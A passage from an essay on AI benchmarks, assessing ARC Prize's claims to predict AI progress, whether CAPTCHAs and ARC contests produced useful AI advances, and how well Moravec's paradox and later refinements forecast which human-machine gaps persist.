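ARC Prize also claims that its scores gave early notice of important changes. ARC Prize (2026) says that earlier versions "predicted and tracked" breakthroughs from reasoning models to coding agents, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark to identify precisely when such reasoning arrived. The main claim is right. In 2024, o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1, though the two kinds of model had looked closer together on many other tests. Reasoning models later became very good at programming.

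"Only" is harder to defend, since these models also made large gains in mathematics and programming, on which OpenAI had trained them. "Predicted" is too strong, because the low scores before 2024 were evidence that language models lacked something, but not of what would supply it or when. ARC Prize's explicit forecasts have a mixed record. It correctly expected engineering to close the gap on ARC-AGI-2, but it also expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines on ARC-AGI-3, which GPT-6 Astra disproved within six months. In March 2026 *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* similarly stated that no existing design explored with human efficiency, which remained true until September.

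A test of this kind is thus good at detecting a gap between human and machine ability but poor at predicting how long the gap will last. The organisers' best evidence that it detects something general is recent. Faisal reports that they link the skills needed for the games (finding goals, planning, memory and exploration) to AI's work on open mathematics, including Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. AI did improve at both in the same year. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, when it scored 7.78% on the hidden games, so skill at open mathematics does not require skill at the games.

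### Was it a win either way?

Von Ahn and colleagues promised that choosing a test because machines fail it would be worthwhile whatever happened, because either the CAPTCHA would keep programs out or somebody would solve a useful AI problem. The record does not show that such a benefit is guaranteed.

Mathematically, a program that passes often enough does solve the problem on which the test rests, but that problem can be very narrow. Yan and El Ahmad's program relied on regularities in how Microsoft drew its puzzles, and Golle's relied on colour and texture. Both programs left sites less protected while adding very little to computer vision.

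A CAPTCHA that no program could pass was also supposed to let a site tell people from programs. But abusers could hire people to solve the puzzles, so a site could have such a CAPTCHA and still be full of bots. Often, the site was open to abuse and the only thing anyone had learned about AI was that hiring people cost less than using it.

When a useful AI advance coincided with the breaking of a CAPTCHA, the advance usually came first and was made for other reasons, as with Google's network for reading house numbers. CAPTCHAs gave researchers a convenient public target, and reCAPTCHA used visitors' answers to transcribe books, a benefit that did not depend on anyone breaking it.

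The ARC contests are closer to the original idea than CAPTCHAs were, and have fulfilled it better. Each puzzle has a new rule, so a program that solves only one is no help with the others, and entries that run offline cannot hire people to solve the puzzles. Some of the results have been useful elsewhere. Case and Danger used the search method they had built for the grids to recover known differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

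Other gains were in engineering. To fit a model with 176 billion weights on the contest's hardware, Frieder removed parts of it, stored much of the rest at three bits per weight and trained the smaller version to imitate the original. Such compression makes large models cheaper to run, but it doesn't provide the insight into learning from a few examples that the puzzles were meant to encourage. Vakde worked directly on that kind of learning with his small network trained from scratch, which scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

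*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the best ideas in outside harnesses eventually end up in commercial models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. It began as a technique for prompting existing models, and OpenAI later built it into o1. If that pattern continues, a contest can be worthwhile even when the winning systems are of little use.

### Moravec's paradox

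The selection effect explains why a gap on a new test often closes quickly, but it does not predict which gaps will last. The best-known attempt to predict this comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving around was hard and perhaps impossible. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly developed and feel effortless, while abstract thought is recent and people do it badly. His explanation implies that the tasks that feel easy to people will be the hardest for machines.

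Erdil made the account more precise. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the genome is far too small to specify them, so evolution cannot have encoded human skills directly. It could only have improved the brain's layout and how it learns. He expects this improvement to be greatest for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival. He proposed recognising these skills by how little people differ in them, as with walking. In skills that evolution has improved less, such as chess and mathematical research, the best people are far ahead of the average. AI should therefore first master tasks in which people differ widely.

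In December 2024 he used this to forecast that software engineering and the reasoning parts of mathematics and research would be automated before work that needs a mechanic's or surgeon's hands. His forecast about mathematics came true within two years. Robots still lag at physical work. Fortune (2025) reported from a conference that humanoid robots could do backflips but still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

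*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) found that an ordinary mirror in the scene makes the programs that control robots fail. Its design avoids part of the selection effect. The researchers favoured eight handling tasks that robots already did well, such as stacking blocks and folding clothes, and compared performance with and without a mirror. On seven of the eight, at least three of five control programs had succeeded at least 60% of the time without one. A drop from a good score after a single change is better evidence of a specific weakness than a low score on a task chosen for being hard, although the choice of mirrors was still a form of selection.

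Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox is a product of selection. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), he notes that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. In a set of 100 tasks, 25 might be easy for both people and AI, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people and 25 easy only for AI. Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI would then be unrelated. But researchers find the first group too trivial to discuss and the second too hard to attempt. If they leave both out, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and the paradox looks like a law. ARC-AGI draws its tasks only from the group that is easy for people and hard for AI.

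He adds that the list of supporting examples has changed to suit the facts. Object recognition was a standard example until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became good at it and people stopped mentioning it. He prefers to ask whether a domain is closed, with fixed rules and quick feedback, or open. He said that AI reasoning could not yet replace experts in open domains such as law or science. The year's mathematical results came later, but they do not refute him, because a computer can check a proof in a way that it cannot check a legal argument.

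The tests in this history allow a rough check of Erdil's sign, and two of them fit it. People differed a great deal on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where all ten testers finished one game and 2 of 14 finished another, and machines beat the games in five months. In *Time Blindness*, people identified 98% of the shapes made of moving dots, so they can hardly have differed much, and no model has a published score above zero. Asirra does not fit, because people passed it 99.6% of the time and a simple program was passing one time in ten within a year. Single distorted letters do not fit either, because networks read them better than people by 2005, although recognising shapes is a very old skill.

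Training data may explain these exceptions. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which applies Moravec's paradox to American jobs, treats the spread of human performance and the abundance of data as separate predictors of what AI can do. Letters and photographs of pets were available in large numbers. Once Peng and colleagues had made many synthetic pictures with hidden words, a small model learned to read most of them. The moving dots could help separate the two explanations, because models should keep failing on them after extensive training if the age of the skill is what matters, but not if data is. Upadhyay and colleagues trained on only 400 videos, too few to decide between the two.
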